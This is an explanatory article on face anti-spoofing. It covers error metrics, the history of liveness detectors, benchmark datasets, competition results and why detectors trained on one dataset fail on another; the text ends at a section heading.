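# What the face anti-spoofing arms race shows about detectors keeping pace with generators

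## What is face anti-spoofing, and how is a detector scored?

Face anti-spoofing is the automatic detection of attempts to fool a face recognition system with a fake, such as a printed photo, a video on a phone screen or a silicone mask. Engineers also call it liveness detection, and its technical name is presentation attack detection (PAD). A presentation attack is an attempt to fool the system by showing such a fake to the camera, while a bona fide presentation is a live person using the system as intended. PAD matters most when no guard is watching, as when someone unlocks a phone, opens a bank account from home or walks through an automatic border gate. Researchers have been publishing attacks and detectors for about two decades, so the field is one of the better records of how detectors fare against people who keep making new fakes.

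### Why a match does not show a live person

Face recognition software finds a face in a picture, reduces it to a set of numbers, and computes how similar those numbers are to the ones from a stored reference, such as a passport portrait. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the software reports a match. None of these steps checks whether the picture shows a real face or a printed photo. A sharp photo of a person contains most of the information the software uses to recognise them, so a good recogniser usually matches it.

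*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which recognisers without PAD accepted printed photos and replayed videos more than 90% of the time, with a few exceptions. The notable exception also rejected many genuine users at the same threshold. The results suggest that recognisers that do better on genuine faces are more prone to these attacks, so progress in recognition does not fix the problem and may make it worse.

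Their own experiments used a T-shirt printed with the target's face. The attacker wears it in front of the camera and hides their real face behind their hands. Three face-finding programs picked out the face on the shirt in over 99% of cases on average, and in earlier tests two recognition systems accepted such shirts about 99% of the time. Masks have done less well in some tests. Two commercial systems accepted custom silicone masks at most 28% of the time, and rejected them at a stricter matching threshold.

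The usual accuracy figures for face recognition don't account for spoofing. *Identity Proofing Requirements*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for services that check identities, allows at most one false match in 10,000. That limit applies to strangers who present their own faces, not to someone who holds up a photo of the account owner. Testers call these strangers zero-effort impostors.

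Photos are also easy to get. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) repeats an old maxim of the field, that "biometric characteristics are not secrets". Social media has many photos of faces, and a hidden camera can capture others. A camera can record a face at a distance and without contact, which makes faces convenient for recognition but also easy to copy.

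### Where the detector sits

In a typical remote identity check, the applicant photographs an identity document and then films their face. The service has to decide whether the document is authentic, whether the face belongs to a live person in front of the camera, and whether it matches the portrait on the document. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is the second of these checks.

*Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yu, Zhao and Lei, 2022) describes two ways to combine PAD with face recognition. In a serial system, PAD runs first and only faces that pass go on to the recogniser, which saves computation when the face is fake. In a parallel system, both programs run at once and the service combines their scores into one decision. This suits hardware that can run both together, and it lets the designer weigh a doubtful PAD score against a strong match.

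NIST requires PAD whenever a service collects and compares faces remotely. Fewer than 7% of impostor attacks may succeed, and an attack counts as successful only if the system as a whole accepts it. When applicants appear in person, the operator must instead inspect the face for unexpected, unnatural materials. PAD in effect replaces that inspection, under worse conditions. As Yu and colleagues point out, a criminal attacking an online check works in private, pays little for each attempt and can try repeatedly, while the detector has to work with whatever phone or laptop the customer owns.

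### Kinds of attack and kinds of detector

Attackers attempt either impersonation or evasion. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to take them for a particular other person, for example to get into that person's bank account. In evasion, they want the system to fail to recognise them. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a NIST test of 82 PAD algorithms, gives the example of someone entering a casino. Another example is someone who wants to enrol a second time under a new name. An evader does not have to look like anyone in particular, so wigs, heavy makeup and odd glasses are all useful. The algorithms in the NIST test generally detected impersonation better than evasion when they faced the same artefacts.

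Detectors can be active or passive. An active detector issues a challenge, such as a request to blink or turn the head, and an attacker has to produce the right response. A passive detector works only from the images it receives, often without the user noticing. Active checks are stronger against a plain photo, but attackers have got around checks for blinking or mouth movement by wearing a printed photo with holes cut for the eyes and mouth.

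They also differ in equipment. Software-based PAD uses only the picture or video from an ordinary camera. Hardware-based PAD adds other signals, such as a depth sensor, near-infrared light or a flashing lamp. A depth sensor easily detects a flat sheet of paper but is much less useful against a well-shaped mask, and Ibsen and colleagues note that a T-shirt attacker can put a hand under the fabric to give the printed face some relief. Hardware is an option only for an operator who controls the capture device, such as a phone maker. A passport office that receives portraits from a high-street shop has only the image to work with.

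All of these attacks happen in front of the lens. In an injection attack, the attacker instead replaces the camera's output with a digital image or video, for instance through a virtual camera, a program that the phone or computer treats as a real camera. The attacker needs no paper or screen, so a detector that looks for traces of either may find nothing. NIST therefore asks for separate controls that check whether a genuine sensor produced the footage, and treats PAD as only partial protection.

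### Two errors and one threshold

A PAD algorithm gives each presentation a score. In the NIST test the scale ran from −1, for certainly genuine, to +1, for certainly an attack. The operator chooses a threshold T, and the system treats anything that scores T or higher as an attack. It can then go wrong in two ways:

- APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) is the share of attacks that the detector wrongly accepts: the number of attacks that score below T, divided by the number of attacks.
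- BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) is the share of genuine attempts that it wrongly rejects: the number of genuine attempts that score T or higher, divided by the number of genuine attempts.

APCER measures security and BPCER measures inconvenience. Raising the threshold T rejects fewer genuine users but lets more attacks through. On one type of attack, which NIST did not name, an algorithm in the NIST test missed 7% of attacks when its threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine images. When the threshold was strict enough to miss only 1% of attacks, the same algorithm rejected 10.5% of genuine images. A detector's accuracy therefore can't be stated without specifying the threshold. Ngan and colleagues suggest that a bank guarding accounts would cap missed attacks and accept some annoyed customers, while the operator of a busy border gate, where attacks are rare and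 long queues are a serious problem, would cap false alarms.

Researchers often compare detectors by a single number, and three are common. The half total error rate (HTER) is the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates at a threshold fixed in advance. A detector that accepts everything has a false acceptance rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of 0%, so its HTER is 50%, the same as random guessing. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. If the evaluator finds that threshold on the test data, the detector looks better than it would in live use, where the operator has no labelled examples of future attacks for setting the threshold.

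The third number, the area under the curve (AUC), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, and random guessing gives 0.5. HTER can get much worse while AUC stays the same. Suppose a new camera raises every score by 0.3, for fakes and real faces alike. The ranking stays the same, so the AUC does too, but a fixed threshold will reject many genuine users and HTER will probably rise. A high AUC on new data therefore shows that the detector's scores still contain useful information, but not that the system in use would still make good decisions.

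Averaging across types of attack can also mislead. A detector might stop every printed photo and no masks, and a single error rate for both would depend mainly on how many of each the tester used. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for these tests, defines APCER separately for each "species" of artefact, meaning a class made by the same method.

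### What an alarm is worth

APCER and BPCER have different denominators, which matters a great deal when attacks are rare. For example, a service might have 100,000 sign-ups, 100 of them attacks, and use a detector with an APCER of 5% and a BPCER of 1%. Those rates would be respectable for many kinds of attack.

| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector accepts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
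| Genuine users | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The detector catches 95 attacks and rejects 999 genuine users, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or 8.7%, are real. The share is this low because there are 999 genuine users for every attacker, and wrongly rejecting 1% of those users produces far more alarms than catching 95% of the attackers. If one sign-up in ten were an attack, the same detector would raise 9,500 real alarms and 900 false ones, and 91% of its alarms would be real. To make half the alarms real at the original attack rate, the service would need a BPCER of about 0.095%, roughly a tenth of its current rate.

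The alarms are still useful. A sign-up that triggers one has about a 1 in 12 chance of being an attack, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. That is high enough to justify asking for a second selfie or doing a short human review. But if the service responds to every alarm by locking the account or accusing the user of fraud, it will wrong more than ten people for each attacker it stops.

The risk is greater than the five successful attacks suggest, because an attacker who fails can try again. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover logging in to existing accounts, allow up to ten consecutive failed attempts before a forced delay if the system has adequate PAD, and five if it does not. At an APCER of 5%, ten independent attempts would give the attacker a 40% chance of getting past the detector at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though. A bad photo that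 failed once will probably fail again, but an attacker who changes the angle or the lighting after each failure can learn from the results.

### Three tests of keeping pace

A claim that detectors keep pace with fakes can rest on three increasingly hard kinds of test.

The easiest test is a same-data test, which trains the detector on one part of a dataset and tests it on another, so the kinds of attack, cameras, rooms and artefacts are similar. Some datasets include mild variation. OULU-NPU, a collection of printed photos and screen replays with 55 people, has test protocols that change the lighting, the attack instrument, the phone camera, or all three at once. Several of the neural networks that Yu and colleagues compare average under 5% error on the hardest of these protocols. This is good evidence that a detector can learn to recognise the kinds of fakes it was trained on.

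Transfer tests measure how a detector performs on data that differ from its training data in an important way. In a cross-dataset test, the detector is trained on some datasets and tested on another, with different cameras, people and lighting. In an unseen-attack test, it is tested on a kind of attack absent from its training data, such as masks when it was trained only on paper and screens. Error rates tend to be much higher in these tests. In one common cross-dataset pairing, most of the older methods that Yu and colleagues list have an HTER above 20%. Passing a transfer test is real evidence of generality, but a detector that catches one set of unseen masks may still miss others. ISO/IEC point out that nobody can draw a representative sample of all possible artefacts. For fingerprints, varying factors such as material, thickness and moisture yields tens of thousands of artefact species,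 and error rates measured on those may not hold for the next material.

The hardest test is an adaptive one, in which attackers know or probe the particular detector and change their artefacts until something works. Average performance matters much less in this case. The ISO/IEC standard gives an example of two systems tested against ten species of artefact. One system stops every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, for an overall detection rate of 90%. The other stops 85% of attacks from each species. The first system has the higher average but is worse in a security analysis, because an attacker who discovers the tenth species can get in every time. It would be the better system only if something else kept attackers from using that species.

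Benchmarks usually measure only same-data or transfer performance because they are fixed sets of recordings. The people who held up photos and masks in those recordings didn't know which detectors would later be tested on them, and they can't change an attack that fails. NIST took more care than most in its 2023 test, keeping the images private and not naming the attacks beforehand so that developers could not tune their algorithms to them. But all the artefacts were of publicly documented kinds, and every algorithm was run on the same stored files.

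Certification laboratories come closer to an adaptive test. *Information About Evaluations* (Bhattacharjee, 2025) describes how the Swiss Biometrics Center tests products for the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology. For a face system, the laboratory builds 14 types of artefact. Six take less than a day to make and require no special skill, and the other eight can take up to three days. The laboratory designs four of those eight against the technology in the product, using information the manufacturer must supply. The system may accept at most 15% of attacks for the lower grade of certificate and 7% for the higher. This is much tougher than testing on a folder of old videos, but it still has limits. The tests typically leave out artefacts that take more than three days to make, and a face-system evaluation at the basic levels lasts about ten weeks, whereas criminals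 can keep adjusting their fakes for as long as the product is in use.

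## How did attacks, detectors and benchmarks develop?

Until 2010 most researchers tested their detectors on private collections of photos and videos, which were often very small. One method from 2004 measured the fine detail in each image, on the assumption that a photo of a photo has less of it than a photo of a face. De Freitas Pereira, Anjos and colleagues, who reviewed the early work in *Can face anti-spoofing countermeasures work in a real world scenario?* (2013), report that the method was 100% accurate on images of four people. *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (Ming, Visani and colleagues, 2020) reports that a larger print, or one at 600 dots per inch, could defeat the method.

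Much of the later history repeats this pattern. Someone finds a property that live faces have and the usual fakes lack, someone else makes a fake that has it too, and a new dataset of recordings follows. In the published record, both are usually researchers because criminals don't publish their methods, so the dates below show when a fake entered the literature, which may be well after someone first used it.

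### Blinking, movement and the cut-out photo

People blink about 15 to 30 times a minute, and printed photos don't blink. An ordinary camera taking 15 frames a second catches at least two frames of each blink. A detector from 2007 labelled the eyes in each frame as closed or not closed, taking the neighbouring frames into account, and looked for the sequence open, closed, open. It reached 95.7% accuracy on a set of blink videos.

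A video of the account owner defeats this check because the person in it blinks. A photo with cut-out eyes also defeats it and is cheaper. The Chinese Academy of Sciences included this attack in CASIA-FASD, a public benchmark dataset it released in 2012. NIST's catalogue *Biometric Database* lists the dataset as having three genuine and nine fake videos for each of 50 people. The fakes use bent photos, photos with cut-outs and videos, each at three levels of image quality.

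Other early detectors measured how a face moves. When a head turns slightly, the nose shifts more in the picture than the ears do because it is closer to the camera. When someone slides a flat photo sideways, every part shifts by the same amount. The method worked even on photos bent around a cylinder, but most replayed videos got past it, and glasses caused errors because they cover the outer parts of the face but sit close to the camera. Another system from 2007 had users read out random digits and tracked their lip movements. That stops most recorded videos, though a photo with the mouth cut out can still pass.

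Anjos and Marcel (2011), in *Counter-measures to photo attacks in face recognition*, compared the face with its background instead. They blamed the slow progress of the field partly on the lack of public data, and released Print-Attack, a set of 200 genuine and 200 attack videos with rules for using it. When someone holds up a photo, the same hand shakes the printed face and the printed background around it. A live person moves while the wall behind stays still. To measure this, the detector computes the average change in brightness from one frame to the next over a region D, which is either the face or the background:

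M = (1/S) × Σ |I_t(x, y) − I_{t−1}(x, y)|

S is the number of pixels in the region, I_t(x, y) is the brightness of a pixel in frame t, and the sum runs over all pixels in D. For every 20 frames, the program summarises these values in five numbers, including their minimum, maximum and average. A small neural network then uses the five numbers to classify the face as live or not.

This detector's half total error rate (HTER) was about 9% on Print-Attack. When de Freitas Pereira and colleagues retrained it for newer datasets, its HTER was 12% on Replay-Attack, which adds photos and videos on phone and tablet screens, and 30% on CASIA-FASD. The error was probably higher because a replayed video can show a moving face against a still wall, just as a live scene does. Retraining couldn't do much about that because the motion cue had become less informative.

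### Texture and local binary patterns

A fake that moves like a face may still differ from a real one in texture. When a camera films a printed photo or a screen, the picture has already been through another camera and a printer or display. Each step can leave traces: printing dots, blur, a reduced range of colours, or moiré, a wavy pattern that appears when a camera's pixels and a screen's pixels don't line up. Texture detectors look for these traces, and for years they were the most widely used kind of detector.

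Their standard tool was the local binary pattern (LBP), which describes each pixel by comparing it with its eight neighbours. Take this patch of brightness values:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 52 | 40 |
| 20 | **50** | 30 |
| 48 | 70 | 55 |

The centre pixel has a brightness of 50. Its neighbours, clockwise from the top left, are 60, 52, 40, 30, 55, 70, 48 and 20. Each neighbour at least as bright as the centre gets a 1, and each darker one gets a 0. This gives the binary number 11001100, so the pixel's code is 128 + 64 + 8 + 4 = 204.

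The program does the same for every pixel in the face and counts how often each of the 256 possible codes occurs. These counts form a histogram, which describes the texture of the face but not where each pattern was. Developers then train a classifier on many histograms of real and fake faces to tell the two apart. LBP is fairly robust to changes in lighting, because the code is still 204 if brighter light raises every value in the patch by 30. But a camera that sharpens or compresses its pictures changes the differences between neighbouring pixels, and therefore the codes.

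Practical versions shorten the histogram from 256 counts to 59. The 58 "uniform" codes, which switch between 0 and 1 at most twice as you go around the circle, each get their own count, and all the other codes share one. Uniform codes correspond to simple features such as edges, corners and spots. The code in the example switches four times, so it goes into the shared count. A detector from 2011 combined several LBP histograms, some from the whole face and some from parts of it, into 833 numbers per image. Its equal error rate was 2.9% on NUAA, a set of printed photos from 2010 that was the first public benchmark in the field.

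The newer datasets were harder for texture detectors too. When trained and tested on the same dataset, a simpler LBP detector had an HTER of 15% on Replay-Attack and 23% on CASIA-FASD. A version that also compared pixels across successive frames had an HTER of 8.5% on Replay-Attack, but 24% on CASIA-FASD.

Most of these detectors converted the image to grey first. In 2015 researchers instead computed LBP codes separately for brightness and for colour. The limits of printers and screens are easier to see in colour, and this simple method matched or beat much more complicated ones. Texture detectors remained weak against good masks, whose surface can look a lot like skin.

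### Masks and the pulse

In 2013, 3DMAD became the first public dataset of mask attacks. Its makers ordered hard resin masks of 17 people and used a Kinect, a gaming camera that also measures depth, to film an attacker wearing them.

A mask can pass a test for flatness, but it has no blood flowing through it. Skin absorbs slightly more or less light as the blood in it changes with each heartbeat, and an ordinary colour camera can pick this up, although most people can't see it. The technique is called remote photoplethysmography (rPPG). A detector from 2016, which Ming and colleagues describe, worked roughly as follows:

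1. Find the lower half of the face in every frame.
2. Average the red, green and blue values over that area, which gives three numbers per frame and three curves over time.
3. Filter out changes that are too slow or too fast to be a pulse.
4. Use a Fourier transform to split each curve into its frequencies, and measure how strongly one frequency stands out.
5. Give these measurements to a classifier, which accepts the face if the pattern looks like a heartbeat.

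If a person's pulse is 72 beats a minute, the curves measured from their live face should have a peak at 1.2 cycles per second. Curves from photos and most masks shouldn't have one. Flickering light can create a false peak, so a later version also measured the background, where any rhythm must come from the lighting. Another version checked whether different parts of the face pulsed together.

A good video of the account owner contains the owner's pulse, so rPPG has trouble detecting video replays, which texture detectors handle fairly well. The 2016 detector therefore runs a texture check after the pulse check. The pulse check also needs several seconds of steady video, which is awkward for uses like unlocking a phone.

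HiFiMask, a dataset released in 2021, challenged detectors that look for a pulse. *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (Yu, Komulainen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the dataset's makers filmed transparent, plaster and resin masks, in some scenes under lights that varied between 0.7 and 4 times a second. That corresponds to 42 to 240 beats a minute, so the light could imitate a pulse. The competition that used HiFiMask couldn't test whether this worked, because the organisers released only every tenth frame to save space, and a pulse can't be recovered at that rate. The makers of another dataset, HQ-WMCA, challenged thermal cameras in a similar way by heating the masks to body temperature.

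### Deep networks and depth maps

All the detectors above look for something their designers had thought of. A deep neural network instead learns from examples which features of an image matter. Researchers first tried one for face anti-spoofing in 2014, and it beat nearly all existing methods on photos and replayed videos. It did better still when the picture included some of the background, probably because the edge of a tablet is a very good clue. But an attacker can keep the edge out of view by holding the tablet closer to the camera.

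The usual training method makes this problem worse because each image is labelled only as real or fake, and the network can use any difference between the two groups to tell them apart. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* that it may rely on arbitrary clues such as a screen's frame. The datasets were also small by the standards of deep learning, and a network with millions of adjustable numbers can almost memorise a dataset of 50 people recorded in one laboratory.

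Depth-map supervision, which researchers introduced in 2017, gives the network a more demanding task. It has to produce a map with an estimated depth for each part of the face. For training, developers need a correct map for every image. For a genuine face, they fit a standard 3D face model to the picture and read the depths off the model. For a photo or a screen, they simply set the whole map to zero. Training then reduces the average squared error

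L = (1/N) × Σ (d̂_i − d_i)²

where N is the number of cells in the map, d̂_i is the network's depth for cell i and d_i is the target. With a map of 32 by 32 cells, each image provides 1,024 targets instead of one label. The network can't satisfy them all by spotting a tablet's edge in one corner as easily as it can satisfy a single label. In use, the system averages the map and rejects the face if it is too flat.

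The network learns which visual details in a single ordinary picture tend to go with a depth map of zeros, but it never measures depth. Even a bent photo, which has some depth, gets a target of zero. This works well for paper and screens but offers little protection against masks, because a mask is not flat and an accurate map of its shape would make it look like a real face. In 2018 one group combined a depth map with an estimated pulse to cover both flat attacks and masks, and released a new dataset, SiW, with more varied head poses, expressions and lighting.

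Researchers also built old ideas into the networks. A 2020 design changed the network's basic operation to use the differences between a pixel and its neighbours. This resembles LBP, but the network keeps the size of each difference and learns how to use it.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Newer detectors often use a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small squares and learns how each square relates to the others. This can help when the evidence is spread across the face. *Face Anti-Spoofing Based on Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a transformer that compares pulse signals from different parts of the face to detect masks.

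Since about 2023, researchers have also adapted vision-language models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP turns a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the sentence fits the picture. To make a detector, developers write descriptions such as "a photo of a real face" and "a photo of a face on a screen", then train the model to match each training image to the right description. The detector classifies a new face by the description it matches best. Some later systems use a language model that accepts images and generates a written explanation for classifying a face as fake.

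These models are attractive because they start with broad knowledge of paper, screens, plastic and skin that no anti-spoofing dataset could provide. But general training on captions does little to help them detect faint printing patterns, since captions rarely mention them. The models still need examples of fakes, so they depend on what the datasets contain.

### What each benchmark added

The table lists the main public datasets, though sources disagree about some of their sizes. Boulkenafet, Komulainen and colleagues report 4,950 videos for OULU-NPU in *A Competition on Generalized Software-based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Mobile Scenarios*. This total matches the way the dataset was recorded. Filming 55 people in three sessions on six phones gives 990 genuine videos, and four attacks for each gives another 3,960. CASIA-SURF looks larger than it is because it counts the colour,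 depth and infrared recordings of one scene as three videos.

| Dataset | Year | People | Genuine / attack | Attacks | What it added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| NUAA | 2010 | 15 | 5,105 / 7,509 images | Flat and bent prints | First public benchmark |
| Print-Attack | 2011 | 50 | 200 / 200 videos | Prints, hand-held or fixed | Video and a common test protocol |
| Replay-Attack | 2012 | 50 | 200 / 1,000 videos | Prints, phone and tablet screens | Replayed videos |
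| CASIA-FASD | 2012 | 50 | 150 / 450 videos | Bent and cut prints, tablet videos | Eye holes, three image qualities |
| 3DMAD | 2013 | 17 | 170 / 85 videos | Hard resin masks | First public masks, with depth data |
| MSU-MFSD | 2015 | 35 | 70 / 210 videos | Prints, phone and tablet videos | A phone as the capturing camera |
| OULU-NPU | 2017 | 55 | 990 / 3,960 videos | Two printers, two screens | Separate tests for new lighting, attack tools and cameras |
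| SiW | 2018 | 165 | 1,320 / 3,300 videos | Two kinds of print, four screens | Varied poses and expressions |
| SiW-M | 2019 | 493 | 660 / 968 videos | 13 kinds, including masks and makeup | Tests that leave out one kind of attack |
| CASIA-SURF | 2019 | 1,000 | 3,000 / 18,000 videos | Flat and bent prints with cut-outs | Depth and near-infrared at large scale |
| CelebA-Spoof | 2020 | 10,177 | 156,384 / 469,153 images | Prints, screens, paper masks | Many more people, detailed labels |
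| HiFiMask | 2021 | 75 | 13,650 / 40,950 videos | Transparent, plaster and resin masks | Realistic masks, pulse-like lighting |
| UniAttackData | 2024 | 1,800 | About 29,000 videos in all | 2 physical and 12 digital kinds | Physical and digital fakes of the same people |

The datasets grew mostly where fakes are easy to make. CelebA-Spoof has over 10,000 people, but its most elaborate attack is a paper mask. HiFiMask, a dataset of high-fidelity masks, has only 75 people. A thousand more photos can be printed in an afternoon, while a good mask has to be made for one particular face. A detector can therefore be trained on a huge number of images that include very few of the attacks a well-funded criminal would choose.

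### Eight competitions in ten years

Competitions show progress better than separate papers because all teams use the same data and rules. *Competition on Counter Measures to 2-D Facial Spoofing Attacks* (Chakka, Anjos and colleagues, 2011) describes the first, in which six university teams competed on Print-Attack. Most algorithms clearly separated the fakes from the real faces, and the organisers suggested more complex attacks for the future. Eight teams competed on Replay-Attack in the second competition, in 2013. Several methods had perfect scores in these two contests. The best entries in 2013 combined motion with texture, or texture with a check on the background.

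In the same year de Freitas Pereira and colleagues found that detectors with respectable results on one dataset could do no better than guessing on another. The third competition, in 2017, was a response to this problem. Thirteen teams received OULU-NPU's training videos and a second set for tuning. The organisers then ran the dataset's four tests, using videos of people the detectors hadn't seen. They scored each entry by averaging the share of genuine users it rejected (BPCER) and the share of attacks it accepted (APCER), using the APCER for prints or screens, whichever was higher.

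| What was new in the test | GRADIANT (%) | NWPU (%) | Organisers' baseline (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lighting and background | 6.9 | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| Printers and screens | 2.5 | 19.6 | 14.6 |
| Phone camera | 3.8 | 18.5 | 11.4 |
| All three | 10.0 | 37.5 | 26.3 |

GRADIANT, a Spanish research centre, had the best overall results. Its program compressed the movement in a video into a single image and computed LBP histograms from the colours. The method was already old-fashioned, but it beat every deep network in the contest. The entry from NWPU, Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, combined a deep network with LBP. It made no errors on the tuning videos in any of the four tests, but its average error was 37.5% when everything was new at once.

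GRADIANT's 10% is the average of two error rates in the hardest test, where its program accepted 5% of attacks and rejected 15% of genuine users. Another GRADIANT entry, trained on extra data from another dataset, rejected only 3.3% of genuine users but accepted 27.5% of attacks. Boulkenafet and colleagues concluded that no entry offered a reasonable balance between security and convenience. The error rates are rough, since the hardest test had only 20 genuine and 40 attack videos for each phone, but the gap between tuning and testing is far too large for the small sample to explain.

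New lighting mostly caused the detectors to reject real users and had less effect on how many attacks they accepted. This may be because the researchers filmed genuine users in three different settings but filmed all the attacks in the same laboratory setup, so the fakes hardly changed from one session to the next. A low APCER (the share of attacks accepted) in that test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

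By 2019 deep networks had become the dominant method, and most finalists in that year's competition came from companies. The competition used CASIA-SURF, a dataset that also gave detectors depth and near-infrared images. The winner, the company VisionLabs, accepted 99.87% of genuine images at a threshold that let through one attack image in 10,000. The training set had different kinds of cut-outs from the test set, but the tuning set had the same kinds. Before the final round, the organisers released the tuning set's labels and let teams train on it.

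Two competitions in 2020 gave opposite impressions of the field. In one, teams trained detectors on people of one ethnicity and on replayed videos, then tested them on people of other ethnicities and on printed photos and masks. Using only colour video, VisionLabs won with an average error of 2.7%, but the worst of the eleven finalists had an error of 38%. The best system that also used depth and infrared had an error of 1.0%. So some detectors coped with a substantial change in faces and attacks, and extra sensors helped.

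The other competition used CelebA-Spoof, and its top three teams had nearly perfect scores. The winner had a perfect score at a false-positive rate of one in a million. The hidden test followed the same design as the public one, which holds about 63,000 images, a tenth of the dataset. If the hidden test was about that size, it was much too small to measure such a rate, and the score only means that the system got every image right. In their review of the competitions, Yu and colleagues add that the test images were very similar to the training images. They showed different people but had the same cameras, lighting and kinds of fake.

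In the 2021 competition on HiFiMask, teams trained detectors on transparent and resin masks. The test added plaster masks and more cameras and lighting conditions. The organisers also banned the large combinations of networks that had won earlier contests. VisionLabs won again with a detector that accepted 492 of 13,027 mask videos (3.8%) and rejected 2.3% of genuine ones, for an average error of 3.1%. The year's other contest, LivDet-Face, supplied no training set, and its winners had average errors of about 14% on video and 16% on still images.

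### How a perfect score can leave the problem unsolved

A benchmark saturates when the best detectors make so few errors on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. This happened to Print-Attack almost immediately. Detectors improved in the process, and they kept improving on harder tests. Several later networks average under 5% error on the OULU-NPU test where the 2017 winner had 10%. But error rates rose again each time the organisers changed the conditions substantially.

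Sample size explains a little of this. Suppose a detector stops all 200 attacks in Print-Attack. By a standard statistical rule, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/200, or 1.5%, even if future attacks are just like those in the dataset. More printed photos would reduce that uncertainty, but they would provide almost no information about masks.

Shared recording conditions matter more. If one team prints all the fakes on the same printer and films them in the same room with the same camera, a network can learn the marks of that printer and room. When the organisers then divide the recordings by person, those marks appear in both the training and test sets, so a good test score doesn't show whether the network can recognise printed fakes in general or only that team's. Yu and colleagues think this happened with CASIA-SURF and CelebA-Spoof, where competing teams could combine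 several networks that had each overfitted to the dataset and still do well on the test.

Benchmarks also arrive late. Blink detection dates from 2007, and the public dataset with cut-out eyes from 2012. Pulse detection for faces dates from 2016, and the dataset with pulsing lights from 2021. Although the cut-out eyes required only scissors, in both cases researchers could report good results for about five years before a standard test included the obvious attack.

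## Does a detector trained on one dataset work on another?

If a detector has partly learned the marks of one team's printer and room, it should do worse on another team's recordings. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues tested this in 2013 with three published detectors: the motion detector that compares a face with its background, the simple texture detector based on local binary patterns (LBP), and LBP-TOP, which also compares pixels across successive frames. They trained each detector on Replay-Attack and tested it on CASIA-FASD, then did the reverse.

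The threshold always came from the training dataset, D1. It was the value at which the detector's two error rates were equal on D1's tuning videos, and it stayed fixed when the detector moved to the test dataset, D2:

HTER(D2) = ½ × [FAR(τ(D1), D2) + FRR(τ(D1), D2)]

Here τ(D1) is the threshold, FAR is the share of attacks the detector accepts, and FRR is the share of genuine attempts it rejects. An operator also has to set the threshold before the attacks arrive. The table gives the HTER in percent.

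| Detector | Replay-Attack → Replay-Attack | Replay-Attack → CASIA-FASD | CASIA-FASD → CASIA-FASD | CASIA-FASD → Replay-Attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Motion | 11.79 | 48.28 | 30.33 | 50.25 |
| LBP | 15.45 | 57.90 | 23.19 | 47.05 |
| LBP-TOP | 8.51 | 61.33 | 23.75 | 50.64 |

When the detectors were tested on the dataset they weren't trained on, their average half total error rate (HTER) rose from 19% to 53%. All six results were close to 50%, the level of random guessing, or worse. LBP-TOP trained on Replay-Attack had the lowest error when tested on the same dataset, but the highest when tested on CASIA-FASD.

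### How a detector can do worse than guessing

LBP-TOP's HTER of 61.33% on CASIA-FASD means that it accepted a larger share of the attacks than of the genuine users. A badly placed threshold can raise the HTER to 50%, by accepting or rejecting everyone, but no higher as long as fakes still tend to get more suspicious scores than real faces. Reversing every one of LBP-TOP's decisions would have cut its HTER to 38.67%.

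So the detector had learned a cue that separated live faces from fakes, but the cue was reversed in the new videos. The study did not identify the cue, but it could be something like blur. The fakes in the training dataset might be blurrier than the live faces because they have been through a second camera, so the classifier learns that blur means fake. In the next dataset, some live faces might come from a cheap webcam and some fakes from a good camera, which would make those live faces blurrier than those fakes.

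Dataset bias occurs when a cue separates real from fake in one dataset because of how its makers recorded it. *Generalized Presentation Attack Detection* (Costa-Pazo, Jiménez-Cabello and colleagues, 2019) compared 13 datasets and found that each had its own bias. Some imitate a person holding a phone, others a person sitting in front of a fixed webcam, and several contain only one type of attack. Anti-spoofing is especially prone to this problem because most of the visual evidence of a fake is in the finest detail of the image, and that detail also varies with the camera (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Advancing Cross-Domain Generalizability in Face Anti-Spoofing*).

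### What more data recovered

De Freitas Pereira and colleagues tried two ways of using both datasets. In joint training, they trained one detector on the pooled training videos. In score fusion, they trained a separate copy of the detector on each dataset, put the two scores on a common scale and added them. Both methods lowered the average HTER from 53% to about 30%, still well above the original 19%.

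Joint training favoured Replay-Attack, which has twice as many videos. LBP-TOP had an HTER of 10.67% there, close to its original result, but 42.04% on CASIA-FASD. Score fusion worked well for the motion detector, which had an HTER of 12.39% on Replay-Attack and 32.08% on CASIA-FASD, only slightly worse than using a separate detector for each dataset. It helped the texture detectors much less. On CASIA-FASD, when one copy of a texture detector was right, the other tended to be wrong, so adding their scores often cancelled out the correct answer. The texture classifiers also showed signs of overfitting, since about 35% of the training examples had become part of the rule that separates real from fake.

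Neither method was a true cross-dataset test, because the detectors were trained on videos from both datasets. The study had no third dataset to test whether training on two helps with a new one, and it calls that question speculative.

*On the generalization of color texture-based face anti-spoofing* later tested seven colour-based methods across datasets, and most of them also failed. Separate detectors for each kind of attack worked well on new screen attacks but less well on new print attacks.

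### Four datasets, with one left out

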